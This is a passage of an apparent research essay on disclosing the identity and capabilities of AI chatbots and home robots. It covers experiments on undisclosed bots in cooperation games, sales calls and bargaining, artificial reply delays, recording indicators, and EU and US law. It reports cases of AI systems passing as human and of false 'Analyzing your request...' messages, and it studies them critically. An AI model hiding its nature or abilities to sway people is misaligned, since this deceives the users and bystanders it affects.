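The maker of a very humanlike robot therefore has a motive to play down its abilities. But the maker could also make the robot look less human, which might reduce the threat without hiding anything. The study measured attitudes to robots in general, so it can't show how a household would react to learning that its own robot can see behind itself.

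Sources disagree about whether people become less willing to use a machine that makes them feel threatened or inferior. In *If machines outperform humans*, Grundke (2024) ran a laboratory experiment with 104 people and an online one with 589. Participants felt that a machine threatened their status if it did work tasks better than people, but those who felt more threatened were more willing to interact with it, the opposite of what Grundke had expected. *Emotionless competition at work*, from the German research institute HIIG, reports that people trust AI less and become less willing to use it when they feel inferior to it.

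People may also feel threatened when a machine works out what they need. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), participants found an AI helper more threatening to their self-image if it offered help before they asked, and this made them less willing to adopt it. A company could take this as a reason to hide how much its assistant infers. However, unrequested help from a person also felt threatening, with an average rating of 2.83, compared with 1.83 for requested help. An assistant could avoid much of the problem by waiting to be asked, and its maker could still tell users what it can infer.

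### The cost of admitting to being an AI

The best-known experiments on the drawbacks of disclosure concern whether people know if their partner is a person or a bot. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each can gain more by defecting while the other cooperates. About half of the participants played with a person and half with a bot that learned as it played. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

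Participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with people. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which cancelled out the bots' advantage. The gap lasted for all 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot and that players do better if they treat it like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

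The participants might have gained from the deception, because those who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (r = 0.58). Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might therefore agree to let machines pass as human in some situations. People would have to agree to a general policy in advance, because a bot that asks permission to pass as human reveals that it is a bot. The researchers compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury can't see the musicians, although the jury knows there is a screen. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responded that people should have a right to know they are dealing with a bot in most situations, or at least when the interaction could harm them.

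It's harder to argue that customers benefit from secrecy during a sales call. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a call from a chatbot or a human employee. Chatbots that didn't say they were chatbots sold as well as proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot reduced the purchase rate by more than 79.7%, which would be a drop from 10 in 100 customers to about 2, for example.

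The company clearly gained from not disclosing the chatbot. Some customers may have missed out on a product they would have liked, while others may have avoided one they didn't need, and the sales figures don't distinguish between the two groups. The chatbot followed a highly structured script, so people may react differently to the much more capable systems of 2026. Disclosure hurt sales less when it came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before.

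A later field experiment, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found that disclosure had a much smaller effect. A truck-sharing platform used a voice chatbot to call 11,000 drivers about jobs. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the chatbot told them at the start that it was a machine. Adding interjections and filler words raised the response rate by more than 5.6% and made drivers more likely to say they would take the job. These additions helped even when the chatbot had disclosed that it was a machine, so the platform could be open about this and still keep much of the benefit of a humanlike voice.

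Drivers were also more likely to reveal information to the more humanlike chatbot. That may help the platform match drivers to jobs, but drivers who reveal how badly they need the work could weaken their position. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, similarly reports that participants shared more personal information when researchers led them to believe that a chatbot was a person. This seems to conflict with Campos-Castillo's claim that people confide in chatbots because they know the chatbots aren't human. People may have different reasons for confiding in a chatbot they think is human and one they know isn't.

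#### When an AI acts for someone

Newer research suggests that an AI could also disadvantage the person it represents by admitting to being an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, and they could leave the third with nothing. Each player's screen labelled the other two as human or AI, though everyone was human. Players didn't know their own label.

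In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round, averaging £0.73 compared with £0.88. Other players left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from the worse terms they got when included. When players with the human label faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on a person's behalf.

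Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate therefore has a reason to want it to pass as human. But the other negotiators would lose some of what it gained by doing so, because the players were dividing a fixed number of points. Groups labelled entirely as AI earned nearly as much on average as groups labelled entirely as human (£0.77 and £0.81), which suggests that the label mostly changed who got the money.

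### Why hiding capabilities is a different question

None of these experiments told people what a system could sense, infer or store. The label "AI" changed how people behaved even when every player was human, so it can do harm without accurately informing anyone about a system's abilities. In *Machines vs. Humans*, customers who were told they were dealing with a chatbot thought it was less knowledgeable, although it sold as well as proficient staff when customers didn't know what it was. Those who were told had underestimated it, and telling them more about its abilities might have increased sales.

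More openness has helped in at least one experiment. Erlei (2025) studied markets where an expert, such as a mechanic, knows better than the customer what the customer needs. According to the summary in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), customers trusted language models less than human experts unless they could see the models' goals. Experts who cared about their customers could win business from selfish ones by delegating their decisions to a model with openly stated goals. Disclosing a model's sensors, rather than its goals, might have a different effect.

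A home robot is obviously a machine, so telling people that it is one may have no downside. Disclosing its capabilities could still reduce sales, because a buyer who learns that it records in the dark might choose a different model. But that buyer would be acting on useful information, so the company can't blame the whole loss on prejudice or confusion. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues limit their result to disclosing that a machine is not human.

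A bot can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it isn't, but a robot can ask permission to keep its camera on to detect falls.

### Artificial delays

Delaying a chatbot's replies hides a superhuman capability, its speed. *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) reports that the airline Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it replied instantly. In the paper's experiment, 202 students asked a chatbot for advice on mobile phone plans. It replied either within 0.4 seconds or after an average of 2.3 seconds, and all the students knew it was a chatbot. The table shows how strongly they felt a sense of human contact, on a scale from 1 to 7.

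| | Instant replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used a chatbot | 4.25 | 3.74 |

Delaying the chatbot's replies made it feel more personal to newcomers but less personal to experienced users. More than a billion people now use AI, so there are far fewer newcomers than in 2022, and this argument for adding delays has probably weakened.

A longer wait can make a chatbot's answer seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues gave 240 people the same chatbot, based on GPT-4o, to help with writing or advice. Its answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for 20 seconds. About 31% of those who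 noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) similarly saw a chatbot's thinking time as a sign of effort.

An artificial delay can lead users to underestimate a chatbot's speed and overestimate how much work it put into the answer. A message such as "Analyzing your request..." during the wait may increase trust, but it is false if the analysis has already finished.

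Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately slow down some tools, but recommend that they either disclose delays designed to affect how users interpret an answer or let users control them. Developers gain if slower answers get better ratings. Users may find the pace more comfortable, but they lose time. For someone who sends 50 messages a day, waiting 9 seconds instead of 2 for each answer adds nearly six minutes a day.

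### Would knowing change what people do?

One way to tell a harmless omission from a harmful one is to ask whether people would act differently if they knew the hidden fact. Researchers could tell half of a product's users about it and compare how the two groups behave. Knowing that a refrigerator has a compressor would probably change nothing, but knowing that a robot's camera keeps recording while its eyes are turned away probably would, at least for someone getting dressed. For example, most of the retired people who planned a surprise party in front of a wall camera took steps to hide from it.

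Artificial delays seem closer to the compressor. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the length of the wait had no significant effect on how often people sent messages or copied answers, or on how much they trusted the information. But the researchers didn't tell participants during the tasks that the delay was artificial, so the study didn't measure how knowing this would affect them. Someone who took a nine-second pause as a sign of careful thought might also check the answer less carefully, which these measures wouldn't detect. The delay would also matter much more in an emergency.

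The test shows whether a fact matters to people, but not whether their reaction is sensible. The chatbot's identity clearly mattered to the customers in the sales experiment. If they hung up because they wrongly thought it was incompetent, the company could try to correct that mistake. Someone who leaves the room because a robot is recording hasn't made a mistake. A company could keep them there only by hiding the recording, and it would need a better reason than their reaction, such as the greater good that some defenders of deception appeal to or a security risk in revealing where the sensors are.

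An average can also hide the people to whom a fact matters most. If 99 guests don't care about a microphone and one is hiding from a violent partner, the two groups will have almost identical averages. People with little choice, such as a cleaner who needs the day's pay, may carry on as before after learning about a camera, but that doesn't mean they didn't need to know about it.

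## Does telling people correct what they believe?

Suppose the maker of the robot with the averted eyes adds a small light that comes on whenever any of its cameras is recording. To benefit, someone getting dressed has to notice the light, understand that it means the robot is recording, work out that the camera can see them from where it is, and respond, for example by closing the door. A notice can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Most studies measure only one or two of these steps, and some measure only whether people like the notice.

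### Noticing a notice

*Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested how often people notice the light beside a laptop's webcam. The 98 participants did a task on a laptop, such as writing an essay or watching a video. The webcam recorded them for ten seconds with its blue light on, once during the task and again while they answered questions on paper in front of the laptop. Participants thought the study was about how people perform computer tasks.

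In the computer task, 28% of participants mentioned the light or the recording when the researchers asked if anything unexpected had happened, and 45% picked the light from a list of possible events. The recordings showed 49% looking at the camera. In the paper task, nobody mentioned the light unprompted, and 5% picked it from the list.

Someone getting dressed near a robot is more like a participant doing the paper task, because they are close to the device but not looking at it. A light on a robot's face might attract more attention than one above a laptop screen, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

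In a second experiment, with 81 people, some participants also saw a large, see-through red camera symbol. It blinked in the middle of the screen for three seconds, then moved to a corner and kept blinking for seven more. The table shows what participants picked from the list.

| | Computer task | Paper task |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the light (light only) | 41% | 5% |
| Noticed the symbol (light and symbol) | 93% | 59% |
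| Reported a recording (light only) | 38% | 5% |
| Reported a recording (light and symbol) | 25% | 18% |

The symbol greatly increased the number of people who noticed something, but it did not significantly change how many reported that the webcam was recording.

The evidence about lights on camera glasses is mostly opinions and anecdotes. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos, describes users of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses who found the recording light hard to notice by day. One user, whose fiancée didn't notice when the glasses took pictures, liked how "sneaky" they were. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites earlier research that also found status lights too subtle.

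Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses in China. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers thought the glasses' indicator lights were sufficient. But the researchers had just shown them where the light was and explained what it meant, so the survey doesn't measure how many people would notice it on the street. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a similar gap in a two-week diary study. That study collected wearers' accounts of bystanders and did not measure how often bystanders noticed anything.

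People also overlook written warnings. In *Effects of privacy warning on the intention to disclose personal information*, Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants ignored warnings in a browser toolbar even though the experimenters had told them to pay attention to the toolbar.

### Understanding what it means

In the first webcam experiment, 20 of the 44 people who picked the light from the list did not also pick the recording. Some may not have known what the light meant, and others may not have realised they could choose more than one answer. In the second experiment, some people who saw the camera symbol described it only as red arrows or shapes.

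A notice can also reassure people when it shouldn't. Portnoff and colleagues cite research on the padlock symbol in web browsers, which people often take to mean that the website is secure, when it means only that the connection is secure. Aryania and colleagues cite Martin's argument that consumers overestimate how much privacy notices protect them. A household might similarly take a long privacy policy as a sign that its robot keeps things private.

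In *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) looked for clearer ways for a home robot to signal the state of its camera, microphone or internet connection. They turned suggestions from three focus groups, with 22 people in total, into 86 signals. They then asked 1,720 people online to each rate one signal for qualities such as trust, privacy and understandability.

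Eight of the ten best signals physically stopped the robot from doing something, for example by having it cover its camera or detach its microphone. The other two were hand gestures, such as the robot crossing its arms to show that it was offline. Covering its ears with its hands scored badly, perhaps because people doubted that its microphones were in its ears. One focus group participant had a similar reaction to a robot covering its eyes: "Just turn off your camera, dude!"

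The ratings can't show whether people would understand the signals at home, because participants read a sentence that gave both the signal and its meaning, such as one saying that the robot crosses its arms to signal that it is offline. Someone who only saw a robot cross its arms might think it was annoyed. A camera cover is easier to understand, but it blocks only one camera.

A robot could also answer questions about privacy. In research from Naver Labs, Grasso, Willamowski and Park (2024) studied such conversations with office robots. They found the conversations promising with both physical and virtual agents, but conversational software had technical limits, and in some cases people preferred to talk to a human. Conversational AI has improved a lot since then. But a visitor who doesn't suspect that a robot can see behind itself is unlikely to ask about it, so the robot would have to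 raise the subject.

### Predicting what a robot can see

An indicator can show people what a camera covers as well as whether it is on. In an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, participants had expected a robot to pass a cup it couldn't see. The researchers tested four indicators of what a robot's camera covers with 41 people aged 18 to 30. Each participant assembled a toy plane using items on a table in front of a Pepper robot, whose camera has a narrow view. If they thought Pepper could see the item they needed, they asked for it. Otherwise they said they would get it themselves. The researchers never told them whether they were right.

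Participants wore a headset that added the indicators to their view of the robot or the table.

| Indicator | What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pepper's normal face | 66% |
| Eye sockets | Deeper-set eyes, with sockets that seem to block the view to each side | 85% |
| Near-eye blocks | A block on the outer side of each eye | 71% |
| Extended blocks | Panels stretching from the sides of the eyes to the table | 81% |
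| Blocks at task | Blocks on the table, marking the edges of Pepper's view | 95% |

These percentages fit one guess per person for each indicator, so 66% would be 27 of 41 people and 95% would be 19 of 20. Everyone did the task with no indicator, with the eye sockets and with the near-eye blocks, and then with either the extended blocks or the blocks on the table, so practice may have helped a little with those two. The follow-up tests compared each result with the 50% expected from guessing, not with the results for other indicators, so the ranking of the middle three is uncertain.

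The near-eye blocks may have helped so little because participants still had to work out where Pepper's view ended on the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that the eye sockets worked better because people could compare them with their own. A manufacturer could build such sockets into a robot's face, so users wouldn't need a headset. A humanlike feature can help correct a mistake if it shows a real limit of the robot.

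#### The people who misread the panels

Four of the 21 people who saw the extended blocks guessed wrong. The panels covered the areas Pepper couldn't see, but these participants took them for cones of light showing what it could see. One thought Pepper could see a screwdriver because "the flare illuminated" it. The headset's images were partly transparent, so objects behind the panels were still visible and looked lit up.

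These four people rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.57 for those who guessed wrong without an indicator. Four people are too few to establish a difference, but misreading an indicator might leave someone more confident in a wrong answer than having no indicator would.

#### Were the original mistakes over- or underestimates?

Wang and colleagues don't report whether the people who were wrong without an indicator overestimated or underestimated what Pepper could see. They assume that people overestimated it by thinking Pepper had a human field of view.

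The layout of the table makes this plausible. Two of the four items were always in Pepper's view, one was always outside it, and one was in view half the time. Someone who thought Pepper could see everything would have been right 62.5% of the time on average, close to participants' 66%. But a mixture of overestimates and underestimates could produce the same figure.

If the assumption is right, the experiment shows that indicators can lower people's expectations of a robot that sees less than they do. It didn't test whether indicators can raise people's expectations of a robot that sees more, such as the G1, which has all-round LiDAR.

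### Changing what people do

In *Be More Transparent and Users Will Like You*, Vitale, Tonkin and colleagues (2018) compared two machines that registered people's faces: a humanoid robot that spoke and gestured, and a kiosk with a screen. Some versions of each explained how the system would process and store people's data. The explanation significantly improved people's experience of both machines but had no significant effect on their privacy considerations with either.

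User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether disclosure works. Someone can appreciate a clear explanation and still act as they would have without it, and a company might be happy with that result.

The same explanation also caused significantly more privacy concern when the kiosk gave it than when the robot did. When both machines gave the explanation, the robot collected more private information than the kiosk. This is some of the most direct evidence that a humanlike interface might weaken a disclosure. However, the robot's speech and movement could have distracted people from the explanation, or people may have enjoyed trying out a robot.

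Aryania and colleagues tested warnings on a humanoid robot called ARI at a science festival in Barcelona. The robot asked 113 visitors about their restaurant preferences and social media use, and they answered on its touchscreen. About half saw a privacy warning before each sensitive question, such as one about allergies or disabilities. Visitors who saw the warnings answered 59% of the sensitive questions, and those who didn't answered 56%, which was not a significant difference. The researchers noticed that some people answered quickly and ignored the warnings.

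These figures may be unreliable. The paper reports that people answered almost 100% of the questions overall, which is hard to reconcile with 59% for the sensitive ones. Its abstract says people who saw warnings disclosed more low-sensitivity information, but its results show they disclosed less (89% compared with 95%). Even if the main result is right, it doesn't prove the warnings failed, because someone with a nut allergy has a good reason to mention it when asking for a restaurant recommendation.

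In the survey by Wang, Peng and colleagues, between 65% and 90% of bystanders, depending on the situation, said they would do something if they knew camera glasses were recording them, most often avoid the camera. But in Caine and colleagues' surprise-party experiment, most people took no steps to hide from a camera or robot they knew about.

Portnoff and colleagues also surveyed 492 webcam owners. Only 13% thought a hacker couldn't spy on them through the webcam, and 19% were unsure. Yet 41% said they were comfortable changing clothes in front of an open laptop. Some of them may have understood the risk and decided it was too small to worry about.

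Even people who try to protect themselves can fail. After researchers told people that a language model could infer an attribute from a comment, most of those who rewrote the comment failed to hide the attribute.

### Timing, placement, demonstration and repetition

Placement mattered most in the field-of-view study, where blocks on the table worked much better than blocks beside the robot's eyes. The webcam symbol also did well because it appeared where people were already looking. This suggests marking the area a home robot's sensor covers, perhaps with light projected on the floor, as well as putting a light on the robot. A sound could reach someone who is facing away, and Wang, Peng and colleagues found that 72% of the bystanders they surveyed wanted sound alerts from camera glasses.

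A signal may attract the most attention when it first appears. During the computer task in the first webcam experiment, all 46 people who looked at the camera while it was recording did so within the first four seconds. A guest who arrives after a robot's light has come on would miss that moment, so the robot may need to signal again when somebody enters the room.

Timing also matters when a robot asks for permission. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, asked 200 people when a robot should request permission to share their data in a coaching session. Half wanted it to ask both before and during the session, and almost all the others wanted it to ask only beforehand, when they were alone with the robot.

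A demonstration can replace a long explanation. After watching Pepper once, Thellman and Ziemke's participants became much better at predicting what it would do. During setup, a manufacturer could have the owner stand behind the robot while it announces that it has detected them. This would teach the owner about the rear sensor, but later guests would need their own demonstration.

Evidence on whether repetition helps is mixed. A review by Aryania and colleagues cites an experiment by Sakai and co-authors in which reminders from a small robot improved people's understanding of how it would use their data, without making them feel significantly safer. But it also cites research in which people kept disregarding browser warnings after seeing them several times.

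Experience doesn't necessarily make people more alert either. Across the two webcam experiments, only 5 of the 24 people whose own webcam had once turned on unexpectedly noticed the indicator during the computer task, compared with 81 of the 143 whose webcam had never done so. Portnoff and colleagues suspect another factor explains this result. For example, people whose webcam had turned on unexpectedly were more likely to cover their webcams at home, so they may have stopped watching for the light.

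Researchers also need to check whether a reassuring signal is accurate. Aryania et al. cite a study by Yang et al. in which a robot reduced privacy concerns by turning away or telling people about video recording. Lower concern after a robot turns away is a good result only if the robot has stopped recording.

### Inferences and superhuman senses

Nilgar and colleagues' study comes closest to testing what happens when a robot discloses its inferences. Participants watched four videos of a coaching session with a human coach, a client and an on-screen robot that had access to the client's activity tracker and calendar. In two videos, the robot told the client beforehand only what kinds of data it had collected. In the other two, it also explained its conclusions, including that a "date night" might indicate "an intimate activity".

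The researchers also varied whether the robot asked the client's permission to share each item, and whether it spoke up in the session without the coach asking. The table shows participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how appropriately the robot handled privacy and how much they trusted it.

| Explained its conclusions beforehand | Asked permission | Spoke up unprompted | Privacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
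| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Asking permission raised the privacy ratings substantially, while explaining the conclusions made no significant difference. But the videos that differed in explanation also differed in whether the robot spoke up, so the study can't separate the two effects. Participants also gave their ratings after hearing the robot share its conclusions with the coach, so they knew about the inferences even if the robot hadn't explained them beforehand.

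The ratings don't measure whether people understood what the robot could infer. Someone who learns that a robot is drawing conclusions about their sex life may rate it as less appropriate because they understood the disclosure. To test understanding, researchers would have to ask participants what else the robot could work out from the same data. Windl and colleagues concentrated on cameras, microphones and internet connections, and left inference to future research.

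There is even less evidence on disclosing a superhuman sense. The statement about the blackout curtain helped Thellman and Ziemke's participants, but it described a made-up ability in a video, and the participants had nothing to hide from the robot. No researchers in these studies told people about a humanlike robot's real superhuman sense and then observed how they behaved around the robot.

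## What does the law already require?

The law may require a robot's maker to tell people certain things, whether or not the information changes what they believe. In the European Union, the United States and China, most of these duties concern either identity disclosure or how a company collects, uses and shares personal data, and few require capability disclosure. People can sometimes learn about a capability from a data notice, for example if it lists thermal images, but they won't learn that a robot can see behind itself from a notice that lists only "video".

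Suppose Clara buys a humanoid robot for her home. It has cameras on all sides and a voice assistant that infers emotions from people's tone. When her friend Omar comes to dinner, the robot chats with him, records him, detects that he sounds anxious and sends the recording to its manufacturer. What Clara and Omar have a right to know depends on where they live and who is using the robot.

### The EU's AI Act

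Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that sell AI systems under their own names, to design those systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, voice assistants and AI companions among the systems the article covers.

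According to the guidelines, the notice should help people calibrate their trust and avoid relying on AI too much. But it only has to make clear that the other party isn't human. It doesn't have to mention what the system does well or badly.

A provider can leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. The European Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". A lifelike appearance makes the exception harder to rely on, while visible mechanical parts make it easier, as with the dancing robot that Slovenia's regulator AKOS gives as an example. But a home robot will meet children and people with dementia, so its maker has to consider what they would notice too. The law may therefore require Clara's robot to announce that it is an AI system, which Omar can probably see already,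 but not to disclose the camera he can't see in the back of its head.

Under the guidelines, a notice is also insufficient if it appears only in the terms and conditions or merely names the underlying technology. Listing a robot's sensors on its box wouldn't be enough either, because people wouldn't learn from it that they were interacting with AI.

The duty covers only two-way interaction, which in the Commission's view excludes passive data collection. Omar is entitled to know that the robot is AI if he talks to it, but this part of Article 50 doesn't entitle him to any information if he walks past while it silently films him.

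Personal agents have to disclose more. The Commission expects them to reveal that they are AI and whom they are acting for. An agent that negotiates with people in the EU therefore can't pose as human, even though players labelled as human got better terms in the bargaining experiment.

#### Notice of emotion recognition

Article 50's rule on emotion recognition is the closest it comes to requiring capability disclosure. Deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system professionally, must tell anyone exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating. The European Commission gives the example of a message before a computer game that tells players the game records their faces to capture their emotions. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the system is used. Players also see the message before the game analyses them, so it doesn't tell them what the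 game concludes about their feelings.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of a face or voice. Detecting anxiety in Omar's tone of voice counts, but inferring it from a transcript does not. A similar rule covers biometric categorisation, so a deployer must tell people about software that estimates their age from their voice, but not about software that estimates it from their Reddit comments. People may find the inference from their comments at least as surprising.

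Clara doesn't have to tell Omar about the emotion reading, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. She would lose the exemption if she regularly rented a room to paying guests and used the robot to look after them, since the Commission counts any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. The manufacturer could have to tell Omar if it used the emotion readings for its own purposes, because it would then arguably be a deployer.

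#### Bans and delays

Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't avoid the ban by telling staff about the system. It is less clear whether the ban protects a cleaner in Clara's home, because the home is the cleaner's workplace but Clara uses the robot there privately.

The Act classes all other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, but the detailed rules for them don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, as AKOS explains.

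Those rules will require providers to disclose a system's capabilities and limitations in its instructions. However, the instructions are for deployers, and the Act doesn't count private users like Clara as deployers.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that its transparency guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

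### Data protection and the Data Act

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, organisations that decide how and why to use personal data must identify themselves and tell people why they are using the data, who will receive it and how long they will keep it. If they collect the data directly from someone, they must provide this information at the time.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which probably covers Clara's own use of the recording inside her home. The exemption doesn't cover a manufacturer that uses the recording to train its software. The manufacturer would have to explain this use to Omar, even though he isn't its customer and it may not know his name. It could direct him to the details through a spoken notice from the robot or a label on its body.

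Even a full GDPR notice might not correct Omar's beliefs about the robot. The manufacturer has to explain why it uses his data, but not how far the cameras can see. It also has to explain the logic behind automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Labelling a dinner guest as anxious would rarely have such an effect.

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives Clara more information about the robot itself. Before she buys a connected product, the seller must tell her:

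- what type of data it can generate, in what format and roughly how much
- whether it can generate data continuously and in real time
- whether it can store data on the device or on a remote server, and for how long
- how she can access, retrieve or delete the data

This is the closest that current EU law comes to general capability disclosure for home robots. It covers the data the robot *can* generate, so the seller can't leave out a type just because the sensor is off by default. If the robot produces a 3D map of its surroundings, Clara should find out before she pays.

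But the seller has to describe only the robot's data, not what the robot can sense. "3D point cloud" could accurately describe a LiDAR sensor's data, yet it wouldn't tell most buyers that the robot can detect someone behind it in the dark. The law covers only data that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable, so it may not cover readings that the robot uses to avoid a chair and then discards. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the main text, exclude information that a company infers from the data through further investment, which could include Omar's emotional state. They also exclude recorded content such as audio and video, so the seller might argue that it doesn't have to list the camera recordings. The seller has to give this information only to buyers and renters, not to Omar.

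Consumer law could fill some of these gaps for Clara. The European Commission says traders must explain a product's main characteristics before a sale and must not mislead customers about them by leaving things out. It thinks an AI function can be one of these characteristics. All-round cameras could plausibly count, given how much the Snackbot's camera surprised people, but a court would have to decide how prominent the information must be.

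These rules may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR and the Data Act were still being negotiated after the changes to the AI Act became law.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The main federal rule on what a robot's maker can hide from consumers is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive trade practices. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, Hartzog (2015) argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should take the lead in regulating consumer robots, partly because it has decades of relevant cases.

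The FTC considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to their detriment, about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so its test is closer to Sharkey and Sharkey's view of deception than to definitions based on intention.

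#### Exaggerated abilities

Some of the cases Hartzog discusses involve companies that made a product look better than it was. Volvo reinforced a car before an advertisement in which a monster truck failed to crush it. Campbell's put marbles in the bottom of a soup bowl to keep the vegetables near the surface. Hartzog sees a similar risk in promotional videos that speed up a robot's movements or simulate features it doesn't yet have. In 2015, for example, the company Robotbase promoted a robot with a video showing speech recognition that didn't exist.

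A hidden human operator can also make a robot look more capable than it is. Hartzog warns that people may tell such a robot things they wouldn't tell a human, but doesn't say exactly when the practice becomes illegal. 1X advertises that employees can guide NEO remotely, so its customers would have trouble claiming deception, though a visitor who hasn't seen the advertising might find that easier.

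#### When silence is deceptive

In a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray drivers with hot fuel, the FTC found the company's failure to warn customers unfair but not deceptive. In the FTC's view, saying nothing about a subject usually isn't deceptive in itself. An omission becomes deceptive when it turns what the company did say into a half-truth, or when the circumstances suggest something false.

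Under this test, a company that sells a featureless box without mentioning its rear camera has probably not deceived anyone. The maker of a robot that turns its eyes away while recording has a much weaker defence, because the movement falsely suggests that the robot isn't recording. A face with two forward-facing eyes is somewhere in between. The FTC would need evidence that it misleads reasonable consumers, and experiments haven't yet provided that evidence.

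The maker of the featureless box could still have acted unfairly. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. People can't easily avoid a camera they don't know about, but the FTC would also have to show that being filmed without knowing it is a substantial injury.

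The FTC has argued in spyware cases that people can't reasonably avoid surveillance they can't see. According to Hartzog, it brought a case in 2008 against CyberSpy Software, which sold surveillance software and showed customers how to install it on other people's computers without their knowledge. In 2013 it acted against DesignerWare and several rental companies over a program called Detective Mode, which used a fake software registration page to collect personal information. The CyberSpy case is especially relevant to Omar because the people under surveillance had not bought the product.

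In 2017, Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle with the FTC and New Jersey. The FTC alleged that the company's televisions recorded what people watched, second by second. The menu described the feature, Smart Interactivity, as providing programme offers and suggestions, but didn't mention the recording. The FTC treated this as a deceptive omission. In 2023, Amazon's subsidiary Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos.

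Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's theories were right. The cases also concerned what the companies did with data, so it would be harder for the FTC to bring a case over a robot that could see in every direction but never stored or transmitted a picture.

### State laws

New York and California require operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires this notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires the notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It excludes voice-activated speakers that don't sustain a relationship with the user or produce responses likely to provoke emotion. Clara's robot might fall under either law if its maker gave it the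 personality of a companion.

SB 243 also requires operators to deal with signs of suicidal thoughts, as 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. Operators must publish their procedure for this, so users can at least find out that the chatbot responds to such signs.

Illinois has a stricter law on biometric data. Since 2008, private entities have had to get a person's written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. They must first tell the person in writing why they are collecting the data and how long they will keep it. Suppose Clara's robot has the automatic "guest mode" that some families wanted, and scans Omar's face to check whether he lives there. Its maker might need his written release before the robot could recognise him as a guest. But if the assistant only measures the tension in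 his voice, and the measurements can't identify him, the law probably doesn't apply.

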